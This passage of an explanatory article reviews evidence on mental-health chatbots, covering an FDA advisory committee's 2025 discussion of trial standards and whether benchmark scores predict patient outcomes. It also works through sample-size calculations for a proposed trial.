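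The review excluded research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The raters also agreed only moderately on which papers to include (a kappa of 0.44), mainly because it was unclear how much discussion of harm a paper needed to qualify.

NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' health records for cases in which chatbot use seemed to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions. Such a search can show that clinicians are seeing these cases, but it can't measure the rate of harm, because clinicians don't record every patient's chatbot use and are more likely to mention it when something has gone wrong.

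### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but no generative AI device for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who aren't in therapy.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members wanted trials that used stronger comparisons than a waiting list and excluded as few patients as possible. They wanted the trials to measure more than PHQ-9 scores, including how well people function in daily life and how often the device misses a safety problem. They also wanted testing to begin under clinicians' supervision and monitoring to continue after release, because developers keep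 updating the models.

The committee set a higher standard for a chatbot available without a prescription, which would need to perform as well as one with human involvement. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that independent investigators should run high-quality trials of such products "over a substantial duration of time".

The Therabot trial would fall short of these standards on its comparison group and length, and the Ash studies would miss nearly all of them. But the committee only advises the FDA, and its advice covers medical devices. Hull told the members that Ash is a low-risk wellness product and that existing rules are enough for such products. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, objected that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection is convincing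 for a chatbot that answers whatever people type, because suicidal people can still use it when it is labeled a wellness product.

The FDA also asked whether benchmarking or model-based evaluation could demonstrate benefits and risks in place of the usual clinical evidence. Neither summary includes a direct answer. A benchmark could replace a trial only if higher scores reliably meant better outcomes, which researchers can test.

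### Do better scores mean better outcomes?

No published study appears to have tested whether chatbots with higher benchmark scores help people more. Therabot comes closest to having both a score and a trial outcome. Jacobson says that more than 90% of an earlier version's replies followed best practice, which gave the team the confidence to start the trial. But a good score and a good outcome for one chatbot aren't enough to establish that the two are related, because a chatbot that scored 70% might have helped people just as much.

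Two other findings provide indirect evidence. In the student trial, people who reported a stronger alliance with the AI improved more, but feeling better may have made them rate the alliance more highly. GPT-4's alliance scores for text counselling correlated weakly with clients' own reports of how they were doing, but the counsellors were human, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

Researchers can't easily fill the gap by running benchmarks on chatbots from past studies. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review in which 136 of 137 studies (99.3%) evaluated closed models without giving enough information to identify the version.

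A new study would have to record the exact model, prompt and filters, and keep them unchanged until the last follow-up. It would randomly assign people to several chatbots with different benchmark scores, all in the same app so that differences in design and reminders don't affect the results. Interviewers who don't know which chatbot each person used would assess symptoms, dependence and adverse events over at least six months.

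The differences between chatbots will probably be smaller than the difference between a chatbot and a waiting list, so the study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. An effect of 0.6 takes 44 people per group, but an effect of 0.2 takes 392. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made the comparison that a developer of a fine-tuned model most needs, assigning 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. With about 62 people in each group, such a pilot can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5 or more.

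Testing six chatbots with 392 people each would require 2,352 participants, or about 3,100 if a quarter dropped out. The correlation between scores and outcomes would still be based on only six points, one for each chatbot, so it would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

A cheaper study could compare two versions of one chatbot that differ in a single skill, such as how well they adapt a technique to the user. If the version that scores higher on that skill also reduces symptoms more, the score measures something that matters to patients. Researchers could also have clinicians score the conversations from a trial and check whether the scores predict each person's improvement, although people who are already recovering may be easier to talk to, which would raise the scores.

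Researchers can't ethically test a crisis benchmark by assigning suicidal people to a chatbot that they know handles crises badly. They could instead compare reports of serious incidents across a chatbot's released versions that scored differently on the benchmark. This would require companies to publish the number of users and incidents for each version.
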